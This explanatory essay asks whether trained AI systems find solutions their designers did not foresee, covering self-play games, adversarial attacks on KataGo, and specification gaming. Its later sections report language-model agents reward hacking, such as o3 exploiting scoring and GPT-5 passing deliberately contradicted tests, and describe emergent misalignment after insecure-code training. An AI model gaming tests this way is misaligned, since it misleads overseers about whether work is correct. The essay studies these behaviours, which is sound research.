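# Do trained AI systems find solutions their designers did not anticipate?

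## What counts as a solution the designers did not anticipate

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Turing (1950) replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency", largely because he had predicted their behavior too hastily.

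Alan Turing's reply attributes the surprise to the person and makes no claim about the machine. He argued that people wrongly assume whoever knows a fact also knows all its consequences. A programmer can write every instruction in a program and still not foresee what it will do. A modern neural network is even harder to predict, because nobody writes its instructions. People specify what they want and supply data to learn from, and a training procedure determines the rest.

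### How training settles what people leave open

A neural network is a long formula containing adjustable numbers, called weights. For example, a small network that plays draughts might receive the board as 32 numbers, one for each playable square. Its own men are 1 and its own kings 2, the opponent's are -1 and -2, and an empty square is 0. Each of 100 intermediate units multiplies these inputs by its own weights, adds up the products and passes on the total if it is above zero. Another 100 weights combine the results into a single score for the position, bringing the total to 3,300 weights. To move, the program scores the position that each legal move would produce and picks a move at random, favouring those with high scores.

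At the start the weights are random and the play is hopeless. After each game, every weight *w* changes by

Δ*w* = *η* · *R* · ∂(log *p*)/∂*w*, summed over the moves the network made.

Here *p* is the probability the network gave to the move it chose, *R* is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and *η* is a small number, such as 0.001, that keeps the steps short. The derivative measures how much more likely a slight increase in that weight would have made the chosen move. After a win, the weights shift to make the moves of that game slightly more likely, and after a loss, slightly less likely. Good moves in lost games also become less likely, but over many thousands of games, the moves that appear more often in wins become more likely. This is gradient training, which adjusts the weights in small steps that each improve, on average, the score on an objective, in this case winning.

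The designers chose the objective, the data (the games, and so the opponents) and the form of the network. Those choices rule out a good deal. For example, a network that receives only the current board cannot exploit habits its opponent showed ten moves ago. But nobody programmed it to value kings, guard its back row or give up a man for a better position. Very different styles of play may win equally often, and which one training produces depends partly on the random starting weights and the games that happened to come up. Turing anticipated this when he described learning as "a search for a form of behaviour which will satisfy the teacher". He thought that a very large number of solutions would probably do so, and expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

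"Solution" can mean the method that a trained system's weights carry out, or a particular thing the system produces with it, such as a move or a proof. Designers may fail to foresee either. They may also fail to understand a method that is ordinary. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that the language model Claude learns in training as inscrutable to its developers. That is a statement about their understanding, and a network they find inscrutable could still contain a textbook procedure.

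The draughts network learns by reinforcement learning, which gives it rewards for outcomes but no examples of right play. Turing observed that when a pupil learns only from rewards and punishments, the number of them limits how much information the pupil receives. Ten thousand games that end in a win or a loss give the network at most ten thousand yes-or-no answers, and the rest of its play has to come from the rules of draughts and from the search.

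In self-play, a network plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. The system generates its own data and does not need human games.

Language models are first trained to predict the next word in a corpus, a very large body of text. At each point the network gives a probability *p* to the word that actually comes next and incurs a penalty of log₂(1/*p*), which is 1 bit if *p* is 1/2, 2 bits if it is 1/4, and 6.6 bits if it is 1/100. Training lowers the average penalty and produces a base model. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Because the corpus supplies a right answer at every step, the suspicion that a system merely rearranges what people have already written applies much more strongly to language models than to a draughts player that taught itself.

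### Four baselines of novelty

Turing separated two versions of Lovelace's objection: that a machine can never do anything really new, and that it can never take us by surprise. He preferred the second because he could answer it directly. The first depends on what the new thing is compared with, and Turing noted that the same problem applies to people, since no one can be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

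Whether a solution counts as unanticipated can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose the designers first train the draughts network to predict the moves in a million recorded human games, then let it improve by self-play. It starts to sacrifice a man on its fourth move, and it wins that way.

| Baseline | What an investigator finds | The sacrifice is |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' expectations | The designers had listed the openings they expected, and left this one out | new |
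| The training data | None of the million recorded games contains it | new |
| The system's earlier abilities | Before self-play, the network already chose it in 3 of 10,000 games | old |
| All human knowledge | A club player described it in a pamphlet in 1911 | old |

Any of these verdicts could change without affecting the others. Designers who know little about draughts will fail to expect almost anything, so novelty relative to their expectations is easy to achieve. Novelty relative to all human knowledge is the most impressive kind, but nobody can fully establish it, because failing to find the pamphlet does not prove that it doesn't exist. An investigator can check the training data if the developers have kept it and will share it, but must decide what counts as a match, such as whether to include the mirror image of the sacrifice. This comparison is of little use for a system that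 learned purely by self-play, because it had no human games to copy.

It can also be hard to tell whether an earlier version of a system already had an ability. Three games in 10,000 might reflect a half-formed idea or noise, and an investigator who had sampled only 100 games would probably have missed the sacrifice and called it new. Researchers sometimes compare a large model with smaller models instead of with earlier versions of itself. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code and found that the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They call the effect emergent, which in this field describes an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, showed almost none of the effect, the larger GPT-4o showed more,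 and GPT-4.1 showed more still. They concede that it is difficult to show that weak models are absolutely incapable of it.

The philosopher Margaret Boden drew the best-known distinction of this sort. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who had it, even if others had it before, and H-creative (H for historical) if nobody had it before. Programs that rediscovered centuries-old scientific generalisations produced ideas that were at most P-creative. She separately classifies creativity by how it comes about, as combinational, exploratory or transformational.

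H-creativity is the same as the human-knowledge baseline, and the sacrifice does not qualify because of the 1911 pamphlet. P-creativity is harder to apply to a network. "Had the idea before" is clear enough for a person, but for a network it might mean that the idea was in the training data or that an earlier version could already produce it, and these two tests disagree in the invented case. Boden's scheme also leaves out the designers' expectations, although several of her examples depend on them. Arthur Samuel's draughts program of the 1950s learned to beat him. Harold Cohen, who wrote the drawing program AARON, admitted that it chose colour schemes he would not have had the courage to use. Boden uses such cases to answer the familiar complaint that computers do only what they are programmed to do. She argues that a program enables what the computer does, but that if programmers could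 spell out the result in advance, there would be no bugs.

One of her examples suggests a way to avoid counting a solution as unanticipated just because the designers knew too little. In the early 1980s a program designed a three-dimensional silicon chip that earned a patent, and patent law requires that an invention not be "obvious to a person skilled in the art". That test uses a skilled person's judgment in place of the designers' own, but it is still unclear how to find out what the skilled person would have expected.

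### Evidence that nobody expected it

Asking people afterwards whether they anticipated a solution is a poor way to find out. In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed a huge study of American soldiers and listed some of its supposed findings, each with a plausible explanation. One was that better-educated men showed more neurotic symptoms, as one would expect of intellectuals. He then revealed that the study had found the opposite of each one. *Solving the Problem of "Obviousness" with Prediction Platforms*, in Behavioral Scientist, recounts his point that readers would have called the true findings obvious too.

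Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, define it as the belief that an event was more predictable than it seemed before it happened, and count distorted memory among its components. In the experiment closest to the present question, from 1977, Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff described studies to two groups and gave only one group the results. That group found the results less surprising than did the other group, which was asked to imagine them. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one repeat of that experiment. It had 608 participants and succeeded, with a difference of 0.40 standard deviations between the groups. Fischhoff's more famous experiment of 1975 has replicated less consistently, and FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success and two failures, the latest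 in 2025. The bias may be less dependable than its reputation suggests, though the effect on judgments of research findings has replicated so far.

Hindsight probably leads designers to understate how surprised they were, but they also have a reason to overstate it, because surprising results are easier to publish. A designer's recollection of being surprised is therefore some evidence that a solution was unanticipated, but weaker evidence than any expectations someone wrote down beforehand.

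The best such record is a forecast. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, proposed routinely collecting predictions of research results, and launched a platform where forecasters submit predictions before the results are known and without seeing one another's answers. Betley's group ran a similar, smaller exercise before releasing the insecure-code result. They showed researchers who did not know the result a long list of possible experimental outcomes, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real ones highly surprising, especially the models' praise of Hitler and hostility to humans.

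After the release, some people said they had expected the result all along. *On Emergent Misalignment*, an essay that collects these reactions, cites Colin Fraser, who said that he had predicted the result and was surprised anyway. He had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, which is true but far too vague to count. In the *Nature* review file for Betley's *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, one referee calls the leap from insecure code to misanthropy "very surprising". Another writes that "it isn't surprising", because Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a single internal direction governs whether a model refuses requests, and adds that the paper's value seems to rest entirely on its being a "surprise discovery". The second referee may be right that the earlier work explains the effect,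 but that doesn't show that anyone predicted it beforehand. The survey is the only evidence here that bears directly on whether anyone did.

The survey has limits. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, called it "a little survey" in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Because its list included the true outcome, it tested whether people found a described result likely, which is less demanding than testing whether they would have thought of it unprompted. Malice in unrelated conversations is also an unforeseen by-product of training on code rather than a solution to a problem. Betley and colleagues state that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had predicted the behaviour, but the absence of a recorded prediction is weaker evidence than a forecast because most people never write down what they expect.

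If no one ran a survey, published beliefs can be used instead, and specialists sometimes state theirs as probabilities. The complexity theorist Ryan Williams put the probability that P = NP at 20 per cent. (P = NP would mean that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.) Lance Fortnow, writing on the blog Computational Complexity (2018), thought this estimate was nearly 20 percentage points too high. We can use such probabilities to measure surprise with the same formula that scores a language model's predictions. A proof that P = NP would have been 2.3 bits of surprise for Williams and 6.6 bits for someone who had given it a one in a hundred chance.

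Fortnow also observed in the same post that his field had seen surprising proofs of theorems that surprised no one, such as the theorem that a fast test for prime numbers exists. Similarly, the designers of a trained draughts program expect it to win but may not anticipate how, so a forecast of its score doesn't show that they foresaw its method.

A published claim that something cannot be done is even stronger evidence, provided it is specific. "Computers cannot be creative" is too vague to make any particular result unexpected. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi put forward in 1999, is a precise claim about a puzzle with *n* switches. Each rule in the puzzle gives positions for three switches, at least one of which must be in its given position, and the task is to find a setting that satisfies every rule. There are 2ⁿ settings to try. Faster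 methods than trying them all were known, but according to the hypothesis, the running time of any method must grow exponentially with *n*. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis, as *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reported. According to the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), the running time of the model's algorithm grows roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*). The divisor √log *n* is only about 2.6 for a thousand switches and 3.7 for a million, but it rises without limit, so the running time eventually grows more slowly than any exponential with a fixed rate.

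The hypothesis was a conjecture that researchers had relied on for nearly thirty years. We cannot infer from this that all of them were sure of it, or what OpenAI's own staff expected of their model. But anyone who believed the hypothesis had already ruled out the algorithm, whether a person or an AI system was looking for it.

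## Games learned by self-play, without human examples

A system trained purely by self-play has no human games to copy, so it must have found its moves independently, whether they are moves people also play or moves people avoid. Games are also useful as evidence because experts had written down what they considered good play in backgammon, chess and Go long before any program taught itself these games. An investigator can compare a program's moves with that record instead of asking people whether they were surprised.

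### Backgammon openings

In backgammon two players roll dice and race their pieces in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. A piece alone on a point is exposed, and an opponent who lands there sends it back to the beginning. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a network that estimates from a position how the game will end. It played both sides, scoring every legal move and taking the best. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the change in each weight *w* after move *t* as

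Δ*w* = *α* · (*Y*ₜ₊₁ − *Y*ₜ) · Σ *λ*ᵗ⁻ᵏ · ∂*Y*ₖ/∂*w*, summed over the moves *k* from 1 to *t*.

*Y*ₜ is the network's estimate at move *t*, and *α* keeps each change to the weights small, as *η* did for the draughts network. If the estimated chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after a move, the estimates for earlier positions were probably too low, so training adjusts the weights to raise them. The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, makes this correction smaller for positions further back. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces *Y*ₜ₊₁.

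The network started with random weights, and its first games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves. Within a few thousand games it learned to hit exposed pieces and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Tesauro's earlier program Neurogammon, which had learned from recorded expert games. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-crafted inputs, which encoded concepts that experts use, and the program became much stronger. Version 2.1 finished one point behind the former world champion Bill Robertie over 40 games.

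For thirty years nearly every backgammon expert had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which means moving a single piece from the 6 point to the 5 point. The opponent may well hit that piece, but if it survives it helps to build a strong position. TD-Gammon instead split the two rearmost pieces by moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point. Robertie published TD-Gammon's analysis in 1992, a few top players tried the split, and by 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

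TD-Gammon also rejected a move played in the final of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and used half of the roll to bring two pieces to the 7 point, where they would block his opponent. Three world-class commentators approved of the move. TD-Gammon instead advanced two rear pieces from the 21 point to the 17 point, and calculated that this was worth nearly a tenth of a point more per game.

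Experts already knew of splitting, since there are only so many ways to play a 2-1, but they had not anticipated that it was better. Their recorded opinion was nearly unanimous against it. The analysis was somewhat circular, because TD-Gammon compared the two plays by finishing the game thousands of times from each, making all the moves itself. Tournament results gave a more independent check. The version that changed opening play had no human games to learn from, but its hand-crafted inputs did build in some human knowledge.

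Self-play worked in backgammon partly because of the game itself. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair produced a competitive player without gradient training. They started with a network whose weights were all zero, made small random changes, and adjusted the weights when the changed version won. Tesauro thought that the dice helped because they force a learner into positions it would not have chosen. He warned that in a game without dice, a program that only plays itself might explore a narrow range of positions and develop a "horrible strategy" that works only against itself.

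### Move 37

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is more famous than TD-Gammon but is a less clear example of learning by self-play, because it trained on thousands of expert games before playing different versions of itself. Its policy network proposes moves, and its value network predicts the winner.

In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth row from the edge, which Go tradition strongly discouraged at that stage. Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, according to Envisioning's *move 37*. Lee later said he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine until he saw the move.

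The probability usually quoted for move 37 is one in 10,000. Gigaom's *AI Minute* describes that as the chance that a human would have played it, while Envisioning attributes it to the policy network. The two descriptions agree, because the policy network that guided AlphaGo's search had learned to predict the moves of human players. The figure therefore measures distance from human play, not what DeepMind's engineers expected. A low probability is also unremarkable in itself, because most of the 325 empty points on the board were bad moves that the network would have rated as very unlikely too. Move 37 was unusual because AlphaGo rated it as both improbable and good.

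AlphaGo reached that result by search. It tries out many continuations before it moves, and at each position it next tests the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*).

Here *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, *Q* is the move's average result so far, and *c* is a constant. Suppose a likely move has *P* = 0.3, an unlikely one has *P* = 1/10,000, and they have looked equally good so far. The search first tries the unlikely move after trying the likely one about 3,000 times, because 0.3/3,000 is 1/10,000. By then the second term is small for both, so *Q* largely determines which move the search explores further.

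*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* explains that *Q* came partly from the value network and partly from fast simulated games played to the end. It infers that *Q* must have been very high to overcome such a low *P*, but this holds only for a short search. In a long search, a modest advantage in *Q* is enough.

The part of AlphaGo that had learned to predict human moves therefore counted against move 37, but the search overrode it, so copying human play is a poor explanation for the move. Still, this is one example, picked out because it was striking, and AlphaGo's self-play had started from networks trained on human games.

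In 2017, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games. It began with random weights and the rules of Go, and after three days of self-play it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

### How professional Go changed

If these programs had found good moves that people were missing, professionals should have started to play differently once they could study the programs' moves. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They analyzed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game.

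To rate a move, they used KataGo, a self-taught program much stronger than any person. KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each move. The quality of the human move is 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so if KataGo's move gives a 55 per cent chance and the professional's gives 52, the quality is 97. To measure novelty, they found the move at which a game first differed from every earlier game in the collection and subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that first differed at move 10 scores 50.

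The quality of human Go play had changed comparatively little in 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other superhuman programs appeared in 2017. The novelty of human moves also jumped, even though it tends to fall over time as the collection of past games grows.

The two changes were connected. Before AlphaGo, novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than familiar ones, after adjusting for the player and the move number. After AlphaGo, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11 points, which left novel moves only 0.09 points worse than familiar ones.

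An obvious explanation is that professionals memorised what the programs played. Shin and colleagues tested it in several ways:

- About 40 per cent of the human moves matched KataGo's choice. The other 60 per cent improved too.
- By move 21, 99 per cent of games had left the record, so a player could hardly have memorised the right reply. Moves 21 to 50 improved nonetheless.
- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the collection, dated just before AlphaGo's victory. Any human move copied from those games would then no longer count as novel, yet the rise in novelty hardly changed.

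Memorisation therefore can't be the whole explanation, although players may have seen moves on their own computers that weren't in the sample of 600,000. A more serious problem is that the study used KataGo to measure quality, and professionals learn from programs of the same kind, so some of the improvement may be players learning to choose moves that KataGo rates highly. KataGo is strong enough that choosing those moves usually means playing better, but the study had no independent measure of quality. It also had no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

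### Concepts that AlphaZero could teach

Much of what AlphaZero learned about chess was already known to human players. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, compared its internal activity with human chess concepts and found many strong correspondences, none of them present before training. This is what one would expect if human players had got much of the game right. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another strong chess network. They could identify concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. The deeper layers may hold unfamiliar ideas, or familiar ones in a form that the test could not detect.

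Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the part that was new. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, which they write as a vector *v* with one number for each unit in a layer. They took positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move. In each they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected, and solved

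minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*.

Here *z*⁺ₜ is the layer's activity at step *t* of the chosen line, and *z*⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of a rejected one. The constraint requires whatever *v* represents to be at least as strong at every step of the chosen line as at the same step of the rejected one. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*, and keeping it small makes the vector depend on few units. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

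Most of the resulting vectors were useless, familiar, or relevant to only one position, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating that concept. They trained the early version on some of these positions and tested it on others, and kept the concept only if this raised agreement more than training on random positions did. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

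The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always reproduced it more accurately than the same number of directions from the human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every thousand original candidates would survive.

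The filter compares games as AlphaZero's network represents them, and a grandmaster might know an idea that rarely comes up in play. The researchers therefore tested the concepts with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

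| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

The published table gives the fourth player a gain of 6, which does not match the table's own counts. Together, the four players went from 25 per cent correct to 47 per cent. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

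The grandmasters' low scores beforehand are better evidence of novelty than their later gains. Some of the best players in the world, with time to think, missed AlphaZero's move three times out of four. The gains are harder to interpret because the experiment with the grandmasters, unlike the one with the student network, included no comparison with random positions. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that such players already search for non-obvious ideas routinely.

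One puzzle illustrates such a concept. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly wasteful detour weakens Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn advance.

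Chess players have long known how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen. According to Schut and colleagues, these elements were familiar, but AlphaZero's combined use of them in the positions they studied was new. Relative to human knowledge, the concept is therefore a recombination, but AlphaZero learned without human examples and had to discover the elements as well.

### A strategy that self-play had missed

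KataGo learned much as AlphaZero did, and it is competitive with top professionals even without search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other networks solely to beat it. These adversaries started from random weights and learned by playing against KataGo, so they too had no human examples. The copy of KataGo they played was frozen, so only the adversaries could adapt to their opponent.

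The first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass its turn when the scoring rules gave the adversary the win. After the researchers prevented this, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a second adversary, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The second adversary won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a setting well above human strength, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

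Amateur Go players can beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and used the strategy himself, without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose.

KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals practised with it, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited this weakness. There seems to be little reason to play this way against a person, who would see the danger to the ring. The solution is unanticipated by nearly any standard, but it is a discovery about KataGo and adds little to knowledge of how to play Go well.

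An enormous number of training games had not exposed the weakness in KataGo, much as Tesauro had feared for games without dice. A program that never threatens its own rings in this way gets no practice in defending them. KataGo's developer then had a small share of its practice games start from such positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, still trained a new adversary that won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when that version searched heavily. They also tried alternating attack and defence for nine rounds, and replacing the type of network, but variants of the ring attack worked every time. Since changing the network did not help, they suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a program has little reason to explore when its opponent is identical to it.

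### Hide-and-seek

We know some of what the designers expected in an OpenAI experiment, whereas for most of the board games we know only what experts believed. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated play area with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls, where one to three hiders played against one to three seekers. Each player could move, grab an object, or lock it so that the other team could not move it. The seekers stood still for the first 40 per cent of each episode while the hiders prepared. After that, the hiders scored 1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers scored the opposite, and neither team was rewarded for touching a box.

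| Stage | What the players learned | Episodes played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | about 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | about 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | about 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | 380 million |
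| 6 | Hiders lock every box before they build | after stage 5 |

Baker and colleagues had believed that locking away the ramps would be the last stage, and the two stages that followed surprised them. This is better testimony than most because it comes from the designers and concerns a specific belief that turned out to be wrong. However, they reported the belief afterwards, and they do not say whether they had predicted stages 2 to 4 or only recognised them when they saw them.

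Riding a box, which Baker and colleagues call surfing, depends on a quirk of the simulation. A player can push itself along even when it is not on the ground, so a player standing on a box it has grabbed can move the box along with itself. Baker and colleagues list surfing among the behaviours that exploited small inaccuracies in the simulation, and they regard such behaviour as unwanted. Only the hiders' response to surfing was both unexpected and within the spirit of the game, and the hiders would have had no reason to use it without the quirk.

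The experiment gives little reason to think such discoveries would continue indefinitely. Baker and colleagues expected no more than six stages in this environment. They also tested whether the skills carried over to five other tasks with the same objects. Players trained on hide-and-seek did slightly better than two comparison groups on three of the tasks, but not on the other two, one of which was building a shelter around a cylinder.

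### What people still supplied

In all these cases, people supplied the rules and a program that applied them exactly. A network can then easily practise millions of times, and in a board game each simulated move has the same consequences as a real one. Tesauro noted that a program learning to trade might have only a fixed amount of past market data, and that a robot faces physical constraints. Success in games can't show that a system would find unanticipated solutions when it has few trials, or when it must first learn what its actions do.

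People's choices also shaped results they did not foresee. When Baker's group varied the layout of the play area less, fewer stages appeared. Changing the minimum number of long boxes could drastically increase how much practice the players needed. In Go and chess, people designed the search as well as the network, and it can be difficult to tell whether the search or the network found a move. However, researchers who study the internal workings of chess networks have found signs of look-ahead in the networks themselves.

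Finally, the goal was fixed in advance. TD-Gammon overturned thirty years of opening practice, but the rules of backgammon already determined what counted as winning. Most research problems have no such rule. People can sometimes write one, as DeepMind did for AlphaTensor by turning the design of algorithms into a game, but people still chose that problem and decided what would count as winning.

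## Loopholes: high scores by unintended routes

When people have to write a scoring rule themselves, it may reward something they did not intend. Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Researchers who study language models usually call it reward hacking.

These cases are unusually direct evidence that designers did not anticipate a solution. Designers want their scoring rule to work, so they would normally have closed a loophole they had foreseen. This inference does not rely on anyone's memory of being surprised, but it can fail because designers sometimes know about a flaw and leave it. Labelling a case "specification gaming" does not show that it was unanticipated. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines specification gaming as the result of a flaw that "the designers did not foresee", which makes every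 case unanticipated by definition. What designers did beforehand, such as relying on the faulty score, is better evidence.

### A boat race without a finish

CoastRunners is a video game about boat racing. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) recounts that OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for systems that learn to race.

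A boat trained by reinforcement learning found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

If a course has *M* targets worth one unit each, a boat that hits each of them once earns *M* units, while each circle in the lagoon earns three. The boat therefore earns more by circling once it completes more than *M*/3 circles, which on a course with 60 targets happens at the 21st circle.

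DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, a bonus for intermediate steps that makes a goal easier to learn. Such bonuses can change which behaviour scores best unless they are potential-based. In the simplest version, the designers assign every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), such as the fraction of the course behind the boat, and give a bonus of Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) for moving from *s* to *s*′. A boat that returns to where it started then gets a total bonus of zero, because it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out.

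The researchers had put the game in their benchmark before they saw the result, so we have good evidence of what they expected. They did not anticipate the boat's solution, although people who play video games have long collected points from targets that keep reappearing. The boat learned to do this from the score alone.

### Evolved programs and a public list

Similar stories are much older than today's neural networks. In 2018 Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues published a collection of them, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. The systems in it evolved rather than learned by gradient training. An evolutionary program makes randomly changed copies of candidate solutions, keeps the copies that score best, and repeats. Gradient training instead calculates which small changes to the weights would improve the score.

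In the 1990s, Robert Feldt evolved programs to brake a landing aircraft gently. One solution applied a force so large that it overflowed the simulator's number format and became zero, which earned a perfect score (also recounted in *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). In a student competition, programs played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One evolved program played on squares so far away that its opponents' programs ran out of memory trying to represent the board, crashed, and forfeited the game.

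Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed those that copied themselves more quickly than their parents. Organisms then evolved that survived the test by not copying themselves under its conditions, a response Ofria had not anticipated.

Evolution and gradient training both favour whatever scores well, which is presumably why both find loopholes. But these cases are only indirect evidence about gradient training.

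Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, maintains the best-known list of examples, which covers both kinds of system. Her announcement of the list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, limited it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". She combined several earlier lists, and anyone can submit a case, which she checks against the definition. According to a comment under the Alignment Forum copy of the announcement, a period of public attention brought in a number of new submissions. The length of the list therefore depends partly on how many people have heard of it.

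The list establishes that trained systems find loopholes their designers overlooked. It can't show whether this happens in one project in ten or one in ten thousand, because people are most likely to report the cases that surprised them, and nobody submits the training runs in which nothing odd happened.

### How often language models exploit flawed tests

Loopholes also turn up in automated mathematics, where Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has exploited flaws in the programs that check its answers. The best counts of how often loopholes are used concern language-model agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps, running commands and editing files. A programming task usually comes with tests that run the agent's code and compare its output with the expected answer. The score measures only whether the tests pass, although people want the code to be correct.

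In 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported how often OpenAI's model o3 engaged in reward hacking. The rate was 30.4 per cent on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and 0.7 per cent on HCAST, a set of software tasks (cited in Luo, Luu and colleagues, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, 2026). One possible reason for the difference is that o3 could see how RE-Bench calculated its score. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concludes that the systems knew users did not want this behaviour.

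Someone usually has to judge whether a system succeeded legitimately. Zhong and colleagues largely avoided this by altering tests to contradict the written description of the task, for example by requiring that 7 not be a prime number. They told the agents to follow the description, so a pass meant that an agent had violated it.

The researchers made two impossible versions of each of 349 repair tasks from real software projects and 103 programming puzzles. In one version they changed one expected answer, and in the other they added a test that contradicted an existing one. On the versions with one changed answer, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the repair tasks but only 2.9 per cent of the puzzles.

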